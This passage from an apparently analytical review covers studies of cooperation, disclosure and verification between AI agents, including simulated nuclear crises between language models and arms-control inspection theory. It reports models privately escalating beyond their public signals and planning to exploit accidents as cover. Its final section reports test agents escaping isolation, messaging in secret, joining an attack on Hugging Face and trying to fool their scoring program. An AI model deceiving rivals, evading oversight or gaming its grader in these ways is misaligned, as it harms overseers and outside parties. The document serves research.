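Selfish saved 8 × 0.68 = 5.4 compared with Mirror by never sharing, but it missed seven shares worth 24.0 in total because only Generous shared with it. Generous shared once more than Mirror and received three fewer shares, because three of the conditional strategies took everything from a player they did not need to reward. Without those three, Generous would have finished only 0.68 behind Mirror. The finding that unconditional generosity does badly therefore depends heavily on which strategies Glass included.

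The advantage of conditional cooperation also depends on the payoff rule. Glass calculates that selfish strategies win when half the endowment is worth less than half the value of the whole. If value is proportional to the amount, sharing creates no surplus. The result may therefore not apply to an AI agent that seeks resources without limit, or to a contest in which coming second is worth almost nothing.

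Agents with well-meaning strategies can also conflict even when they understand each other perfectly. The Cooperation coalition strategy takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity supports defectors, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from unconditional cooperators. Each therefore takes everything from the other, although both share with ordinary reciprocators and refuse to share with Selfish. Glass finds that a population would do almost equally well under either rule, so the two waste their surplus over a difference that hardly matters. A and B could have the same problem if both disclosed sincere promises to punish only aggressors but disagreed about who was an aggressor.

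To check the judge, Glass had two other models decide the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions matched the original ones in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5's in 78. All the mismatches were in borderline cases. This shows that the results don't depend on one model's quirks, though the three models could share a bias from similar training.

The judge also settled a question that the strategies left open. When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule "share if the other would share with me" is satisfied if both agents share, but also if both take. FairBot's search for a proof leads to cooperation in such a case, but here the language model chose the cooperative reading. Glass defends this reading as what the author of such a strategy would have meant. In a real dispute, A and B would have to trust whoever interpreted the strategies, or each would use its own model and might get a different answer.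 The work is a preprint by a single author, and nine short strategies are a small sample of what agents might write.

### Contracts, mediators and records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation using the same models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each model was told only to maximise its own points, and the prompts left out the games' names to make a memorised answer less likely.

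In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see a record of what the new partner has done.
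- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does, so that nobody can exploit a player who delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, it keeps only 1 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating then pays better whatever the other player does.

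In the mediator and contract experiments, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use. A player could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to accept the winning contract. The experiments left out cheap talk because defecting has the higher payoff with or without it.

The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

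| Mechanism | Average over all pairings or groups | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners included | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less when no mechanism enforced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With a mechanism in place, the more capable models generally did better than GPT-4o, and they most often cited their own payoff as the reason for their choices. Their cooperation therefore didn't depend on a peaceful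 disposition, which is encouraging for cases where nobody can verify an agent's goals.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in these games, although mutual defection also remains stable. The large differences between the mechanisms must therefore come from how well the models used them. Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, and selection raised the average by making weaker players rarer.

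Reputation did worst, which bears on whether A could rely on B's record. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about past partners made the results worse. They may have had trouble interpreting a long history, so better models or a simpler presentation of the record could improve the results.

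The contracts also had weaknesses. Claude sometimes accepted or offered terms that were too generous to the other side, and earned 56% on average, while Gemini without reasoning earned 114%. Scores can exceed 100% because contracts can move payoffs from one player to another. Contracts were also the only mechanism that did not help GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in a stag hunt, which suggests that they may confuse weaker models. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

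### Nobody could run a different program

In each of these experiments, the organisers made sure that the disclosed strategy was the one used. They ran the programs players submitted, the judge applied the strategies as written, and contract payments were automatic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge assuming perfect transparency, and Glass says his strategies are "legible with certainty". The experiments therefore show what agents do once they have verified intentions, but not whether they could verify them.

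Outside the laboratory, A and B would need a substitute for the organisers. A contract that fines B for building an intrusion tool works only if someone notices the tool and can collect the fine. Repeated play produced 59% of the possible gain without requiring anyone to verify a strategy. But it requires players to see what others did in the previous round, and in those games no player could win decisively enough to prevent another round.

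To test verification itself, experimenters would have to let agents cheat on their disclosures. They could use the prisoner's dilemma, where disclosure has the most to contribute, and assign pairs of agents at random to four conditions:

| Condition | What B can do | What A can do |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Choose freely | See nothing |
| Enforced disclosure | Run only the program it shows | Read the program |
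| Unchecked disclosure | Secretly run another program | Read the program shown |
| Checked disclosure | Secretly run another program | Read it and spend a limited budget on checks |

The difference between the first two conditions would measure the value of enforced disclosure. The last two would show how much of that value remains when B can cheat, and how much of the loss A's checks can recover. The checks could include attestation, surprise tests and access to B's weights. In some pairs, B should also control a second machine that A doesn't know about.

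B's side would need an incentive to win. Teams of people and AI systems could earn money for each undetected replacement, and they should be able to learn from their failures and try again. Some B agents should be honest, without A knowing which, so that the experimenters can also count false alarms.

The experimenters could then compare the detection rate with the rate needed to deter cheating, which was one half with the payoffs used for program games. With 100 attempted replacements, they could estimate a rate near one half to within about ten percentage points, so they should plan for several hundred attempts and repeat the test whenever the attackers find a new method. They would learn more if the check failed than if it succeeded, since a check that stops every team in the experiment may still miss a trick that no team thought of.

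## Simulated crises between language models

In the experiments on contracts and disclosed strategies, the organisers enforced whatever the agents had agreed. Nobody does this for two nuclear powers in a crisis, so each has to judge the other by its words and past actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated such crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

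The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology, 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious president. State Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a premier known for unpredictable gestures. Each game uses one of seven scenarios, such as a test of an alliance, a contest for mineral deposits or the fear of a first strike.

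On every turn, each leader picks one of 30 actions. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten involve nuclear weapons, from a hint that the leader is considering their use to an attack on the rival's capital. Payne gives each action a value between −95 and 1000 but shows the models only the descriptions.

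### How a turn works

1. Both models read about the crisis, the balance of forces and what the rival announced and did over the last five turns. A major deception stays in view for longer.
2. Each model assesses how well the rival's announcements match its actions, and how well each side judges the other.
3. It predicts the rival's next action and rates the risk of a miscalculation.
4. It writes a public signal of what it intends to do, often with a threat attached. It then privately chooses an action, which can differ from the signal.
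5. The program reveals both actions at once. The side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and fighting wears down both sides' forces.
6. A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moves it one to three steps up the list. Only the side that suffers the accident knows it was one.
7. A lead of 5 points in territory wins the game. Otherwise play continues to turn 40 or an earlier deadline.

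The paper's appendices are inconsistent about when the rival sees a signal. In one, signals are the only way to communicate within a turn, but in another, they become visible a turn later. If the second account is right, the sender could not use a signal to warn the rival about the action that went with it, and the signal would only add to the sender's record.

### A good record at low stakes

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

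| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched its signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Stopped short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 look about equally reliable overall, but Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. When its action was worth less than 200 points, which covers everything short of a nuclear test, it matched the signal 84% of the time. Claude went further than it had signaled in 70% of cases between 200 and 500 points, and in 60% of cases above 500. This difference is hard to see in the overall figure because most of Claude's actions, about three-quarters judging by these percentages, were in the lowest group.

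The low-stakes turns revealed little about whether a rival was honest. Suppose A thinks its rival is equally likely to be one of two types. An honest rival keeps 90% of its announcements at any level, while a rival like Claude keeps 84% at low stakes and about a third at high stakes. If A sees five kept announcements at low stakes, the chance that the rival is honest rises only from 50% to 59%, because both types would usually produce that record. One broken announcement at the nuclear level would instead lower it to 13%, but A would learn this only after the rival had acted. Leskelä had predicted that honesty at low stakes would be weak evidence.

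Payne's measure of matches exaggerates the contrast. All the conventional actions lie within 100 points, so a leader could announce artillery exchanges (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as having kept its word. At the nuclear level, almost any single step up counts as breaking it. Payne also groups turns by the action Claude took, but a rival needs to know how often a severe action follows a mild announcement.

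It is also unclear whether Claude planned the pattern. Payne says Claude was deliberately building trust, and quotes it as acknowledging the strategy. But in the quoted passage, Claude explains why it is escalating beyond the action it expects from its opponent, rather than beyond its own signals. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept exceeding its signals and attributed this to poor self-control. Under either explanation, GPT-5.2 needed to predict Claude's next escalation, which it usually underestimated.

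### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 misled its rivals in a different way. It was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents came to expect restraint, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply as the end approached.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Average value of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
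| Share of games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450) | 17% | 100% |

In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude interpreted as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

GPT-5.2 may not have been hiding anything in the earlier turns, when it could hold back and still have a chance of winning later. On the last turn of a contest for minerals, it wrote that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". Its rivals had good evidence of how it would act while turns remained, but almost none of how it would act on the last one.

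Such moments were hard to foresee from the models' average forecasting accuracy. Claude's predictions missed the rival's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But 6% to 11% of predictions, depending on the model, were at least 200 points too low. At those rates, a leader would make one or two such errors in a 15-turn game, and one could be enough to lose.

The evidence for a deadline effect is suggestive. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3% of the time if deadlines made no difference. The reversal also appears in its games against Claude alone, where GPT-5.2 lost all three without a deadline and none of the three with one.

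However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. In the first-strike scenario, leaders were told that hesitation meant certain destruction and that success required nuclear action. In another, each leader was told that defeat would bring the end of its government and that "all options must be considered". The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated, but reports no figures for them. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

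### Escalation without concessions

Both sides made nuclear signals or went further in 95% of the games. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and the level of threatening the other's cities in 76%. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice in circumstances that the paper describes inconsistently.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of roughly 650 choices.

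Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models avoided concessions to protect their reputations. A simpler explanation is the rules, which give territory to whichever side escalates further, so a concession loses ground unless the rival concedes at least as much. The scenarios also include warnings that backing down will lose allies or invite new challenges. A strategic nuclear threat scores its full value only after one side has crossed the threshold of nuclear use. It isn't clear, however, how much of the scoring the models understood.

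These rules also limit what the games can show about rivals that would both prefer peace. One side's territorial gain is the other's loss, and equal escalation leaves the score unchanged, just as mutual restraint does, although Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual escalation destroys forces and, in the story, cities, but every game still has a winner. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear signal. One side narrowly won under the scoring rules, though an outside observer might call the game the best result of the tournament.

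Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 conditional threats. The paper gives the rate after an action at the level of nuclear use as 14% in one place and 18% in another. It doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so threats could have helped a little, had no effect or made matters worse.

### Does credibility speed up conflict?

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict, based on the three games that models played against themselves. Under ordinary deterrence theory, two sides that believe each other's threats should instead be more careful.

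| Model on both sides | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the claim, but the GPT-5.2 game contradicts it, because credibility was equally high and the game still ran to the maximum length. The pair with low credibility was the first to turn to nuclear weapons. The scenarios also differed. Claude's game involved a shift in power, GPT-5.2's a test of an alliance, and Gemini's a deadline. Because both the model and the scenario varied, these three games cannot isolate the effect of credibility.

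The simulations better illustrate that it matters what an agent is credible about. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" more often than any other model's, and in games without a deadline they mostly believed it would hold back. Claude and Gemini used this to take territory from it, but another copy of GPT-5.2 did not. The promise-breaking experiments showed a similar gap between honesty and cooperation.

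### Accidents that looked like attacks

Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the affected side that its escalation was unintended and prompted it to consider telling the rival, but no model told its rival. Several planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude, for example, wrote that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing people's behaviour to their character and overlooking their circumstances. But the inference is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 10% of nuclear-level actions go wrong. If a rival deliberately escalates further than it signalled 65% of the time at this level, roughly as Claude did, an unannounced escalation has only about a 15% chance of being an accident. If the rival does so 5% of the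 time, the chance is about 69%. An agent should therefore give a restrained rival the benefit of the doubt and be wary of an aggressive one.

Admitting an accident might not have helped much either, because an aggressor could claim one after every attack. The other side would have little reason to believe the admission without proof of what had been ordered.

Some of the apparent deception may have been accidental. The published percentages imply that the models went beyond their signals about 105 times. Payne does not say whether he removed accidents before counting, and if he did not, they could account for as many as 46 of those cases. Accidents cannot explain most of Claude's behaviour at high stakes, since the chance of one was never above 15%.

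The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of how GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war (1000). According to the main text, the model chose a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both choices to 1000. Four footnotes say instead that it chose full nuclear war. The main text is probably right, because it gives the original choices and they fit the rules, with 950 one step below 1000 and 725 three steps below.

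This changes how to interpret the game that began with the choice of 725. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had bluffed, announcing a nuclear threat but launching only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it announced the campaign of tactical strikes. Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation to strike by surprise. But if an accident caused the full-scale attack, GPT-5.2 had announced exactly what it chose, and only the earlier bluffs could have misled Gemini. If signals also appeared a turn late, Gemini had no chance to act on the accurate announcement.

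Gemini also misread warnings before it deliberately chose full nuclear war. In the first-strike scenario, each side read that the other was preparing to attack. GPT-5.2 then announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, while its actual use of nuclear weapons increased more slowly. Gemini took the warnings as cover for an attack and struck first on turn 4. This looks like Schelling's reciprocal fear, although the experimenters introduced that fear through the scenario.

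The same scenario went differently when Claude faced Gemini. Claude treated the intelligence report as doubtful and returned its forces to their starting positions, and by turn 4 it had described the situation as a security dilemma. Gemini de-escalated in response. The models could therefore recognise a spiral and step back from it, but Gemini's restraint did not prevent its defeat when Claude later escalated step by step.

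### Calmer settings

Payne's tournament built on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes that experiment and reruns part of it. In the original, eight agents built on the same model each led a country through 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. Rivera and colleagues ran this with five models and three starting situations. Every model escalated at first, entered arms races and had not de-escalated by the end. The escalations were often sudden and followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

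Elbaum and Panter tested how much of this depended on the set-up. They ran each version of the simulation ten times, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and a neutral starting situation. Some versions lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Set-up | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
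| Original (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The effect of temperature suggests that chance caused some of the escalation. Scores run from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack, so an occasional unlikely choice can raise the average far more than it can lower it. A rival would still need to prepare for an attack that a model chose by chance.

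Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a simple change can reduce escalation, but even the calmest versions escalated over the 14 days. The prompt about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, but the ten original runs had included only about six. The study did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals.

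More importantly for rivals, every country received the same calming prompt. A country that received it alone might lose, since GPT-5.2 lost every one of Payne's games in which it held back against another model. A government could reasonably want to add such a prompt only if its rival did too, and it would then have to verify the rival's instructions.

### Single questions about nuclear policy

The newest of these studies gives the models no opponent. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 short scenarios, each with a fixed set of answers. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

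In the benchmark's crisis questions, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, but models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet it reached nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's study.

Part of this gap comes from counting games instead of choices. A game in the tournament involved about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of all games would include one. Payne's counts imply that between 4% and 11% of choices reached the level of nuclear use, and at 7% about nine in ten games would include such a choice. His count also includes threats against cities, because they rank above a tactical strike on the list. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the rival's behaviour or the experience of losing over many turns,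 and the two studies can't separate these.

Alarming language alone seems to have a smaller effect than Payne's deadlines did. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike to some questions, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing a nuclear threat or attack rose from 12.8% to 17.0%. Its behavior changed far more in Payne's tournament.

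The country a model was advising made more difference. Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap could reflect the countries' actual policies. The effect of the assigned country also raises doubts about the "strategic personalities" that Payne found. He calls Gemini a madman, partly because it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But the game's instructions describe Beta's leader as unpredictable, and Claude made a similar remark when it played Beta. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style. Each model played at most 14 games, spread over seven scenarios, which is little data for separating a model's own style from the effect of its assigned role.

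The benchmark results also show that one run is a poor basis for judging a model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne mostly ran a single game for each combination of players and scenario. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested, as he expected, so his results are better evidence of what can happen than of what a current model would do.

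The studies' results conflict on whether models favor arming. Rivera and colleagues found arms races with every model. In the benchmark, at least 99% of each model's answers advised a country without nuclear weapons not to build them, but these questions usually mentioned that doing so would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no rival was arming at the same time. The models were less cooperative on arms control, refusing an agreement in 41% to 72% of their answers.

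None of these studies put the same decisions to human players, so it is unclear how people would have behaved. Jensen and colleagues cite a separate wargame about the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### Nobody could check a rival's intentions

None of these studies gave the agents a means of verification. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation and in the rerun, countries could respond to others' actions but could not inspect their plans. The benchmark had no rival to inspect. In Payne's games, the leaders received estimates of each other's forces and a record of past signals and actions, but they could not read each other's orders or instructions, and the program did not enforce promises.

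A fuller record might not have helped them, because a leader saw the rival's action only after choosing its own, and the lead could change hands in one or two moves. When Claude played itself, one side was almost four points behind on turn 5 and won on turn 7. The breakout time was therefore about as short as the time needed to notice an attack and respond. A useful check would have to reveal the rival's action before it took effect.

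Payne has published his code, so other researchers could add such checks. They could let a leader show the rival a certified copy of the order it gave, which would prove that an escalation was an accident. They could also let each side submit an order that takes effect only if the other's is equally restrained, as in a program game. They would have to change the scoring too, so that both sides gained from peace.

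Some evidence suggests that models would propose conditions if they could. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of their questions with "None of the above" added as an answer. On arms control, 14 of 24 responses rejected both joining the agreement and refusing it, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The researchers did not classify the conditions by whether they included inspections.

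## The record outside the laboratory: arms control, markets and deployed agents

Unlike the leaders in the simulated crises, real states can inspect each other, but they have seldom agreed to, and they usually arm without agreed limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the danger, mentioned earlier, that inspections pose to the inspected state. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could always admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

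### Two conditions for an inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can arm in secret and A watches for it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. G is what B gains if it succeeds, and S is the most that A can offer B for keeping the deal. Leaving out the small discount on the next period's payoffs, B keeps the deal if

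(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is B's expected loss, because B forfeits S if A detects the attempt or the finished weapon appears. Suppose S is 3, G is 12 and k is 0.3. A then needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a failed attempt if B has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 63% if B's chance is 20%.

A must also prefer the deal to an attack that uses what its inspectors have learned. Suppose the deal is worth 5 to A (all these numbers are invented), and more intrusive inspections make an attack more attractive.

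| Inspection | Chance of detecting an attempt | Value to A of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2 |
| Sensor at the factory gate | 30% | 3 |
| Visits to declared sites | 45% | 4 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 80% | 7 |

The sensor is enough if B arms slowly. Detecting rapid arming would require inspections at any site, but with that access A would rather attack than keep the deal. So B refuses to let the inspectors in, and both sides continue arming.

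If inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, A and B could always find a workable deal, however fast B could arm. B would have armed without a deal, so with perfect monitoring A loses nothing by trying one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. However, they assume that a state can react soon after it sees a breach. If A has closed its own programme under the deal and needs 50 days to restart it, the deal delays A's response by 50 days.

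### Iraq's palaces

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm this from outside, because Iraq had hidden such work before. Inspectors therefore wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the security office responsible for hiding the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

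Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose they initially saw a 50% chance that Iraq was hiding weapons, and thought that 90% of guilty states would obstruct inspectors but only 10% of innocent ones would. Obstruction would then raise the chance to 90%. But if 70% of innocent states in Iraq's position would also obstruct inspectors, for fear of a coup, the chance would rise only to 56%.

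Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors enforcing AI agreements could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors do. The rule would discourage stalling, but it would also punish an honest agent that refused because it feared what its rival might learn.

In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime, which supports this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without this danger is harder to accept, because a government that planned to resume its weapons work had another reason to dislike permanent inspectors.

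Coe and Vaynman's account also fits the treaties that states signed between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the great powers could limit them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have discovered how few war supplies it had. Software is more like aircraft than battleships in this respect, and they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships.

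The arms races in the three settings studied (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but their share of spending doesn't show how often the danger of inspection prevented an agreement.

### The INF Treaty and Able Archer

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

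In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The sensor had improved, but Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that the visits would hardly affect the balance of power. A better sensor might have achieved little if the leaders had still thought the secrets were vital.

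In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had to judge whether NATO intended to attack, and counting missiles would not have settled that question. Soviet commanders raised the alert level of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war. In 1990, an intelligence advisory board to the American president concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

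On either view, the Soviet Union needed evidence about what NATO would do next rather than about its stock of weapons. A Soviet observer inside the headquarters could have confirmed that the staff were only rehearsing, but would also have seen the procedures NATO most wanted to protect. Agent A would have the same difficulty if B ran a full test of its defences, which might look from outside like preparation for an attack.

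Inspections also last only as long as the parties allow them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several abandoned agreements. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

### Could software reveal less?

A and B could try to use the sealed machines and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to build a better version of the missile sensor, one that releases only the answer "complies" or "does not comply". A program might report that one fact and keep nothing else, whereas a human inspector who has walked through a palace can't forget the layout.

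Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if A chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million, such as the exact configuration of B's network. B would therefore want to fix the questions in advance, but a dishonest B could then prepare for them. The agents would have to find questions that are hard to cheat on even when B knows them in advance.

Software is also harder to search for. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the banned item is small, quick to produce or similar to something permitted, and an intrusion tool is all three. A sealed checker would reduce what A learns from each machine, but A would have to check many more machines. Very large computing projects are more like battleships, which are easier to find.

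A neutral inspector could in theory learn everything about B and tell A only whether B was complying. But inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated, and a jointly built AI inspector would be an equally valuable target. If the inspector could also shut down B's machines to punish a violation, whoever captured it would gain a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

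### The five-second pause

Automated markets provide a record of programs reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets.

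According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the regulators traced the trigger to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop, because when other programs traded faster, volume rose and the selling program sped up, even if the others were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

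The trade publication FOW gives the figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Over the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000.

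At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. After that, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The large seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on that program stopping. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

But this was a single event, and nobody can say what prices would have done without the pause. Buyers of individual shares also became scarce at about the same time, so pausing one market did not calm the others. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the safeguard had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

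The exchange could stop every program in that market at once, so none had to trust the others to stop. A and B have no such exchange between their networks. If A paused alone, B would gain time to attack. Even a joint pause would help only if it also stopped secret work on the intrusion tool. A pause is most useful when both agents are peaceful and one has misread an event, such as an accidental escalation in the simulated crises.

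The crash is also weak evidence about deliberate deception. The official report found no market manipulation, according to a newspaper account quoted by the journalist Drum (2010). But in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. Such an order falsely signals an intention to sell, and it costs the trader almost nothing if he cancels it before anyone accepts it. But Sarao was trying to make money, not to disable his competitors, so the crash does not show whether a pause would work against an agent trying to disable others.

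### Agents that relied on each other's messages

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them hoped to learn how to fool the program that would score their work. The details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

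Agents sometimes checked each other's technical claims by repeating the work. After one agent reported a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then turned to the attack. An agent that can repeat a result doesn't need to trust whoever reported it, but it can't test another agent's promise this way.

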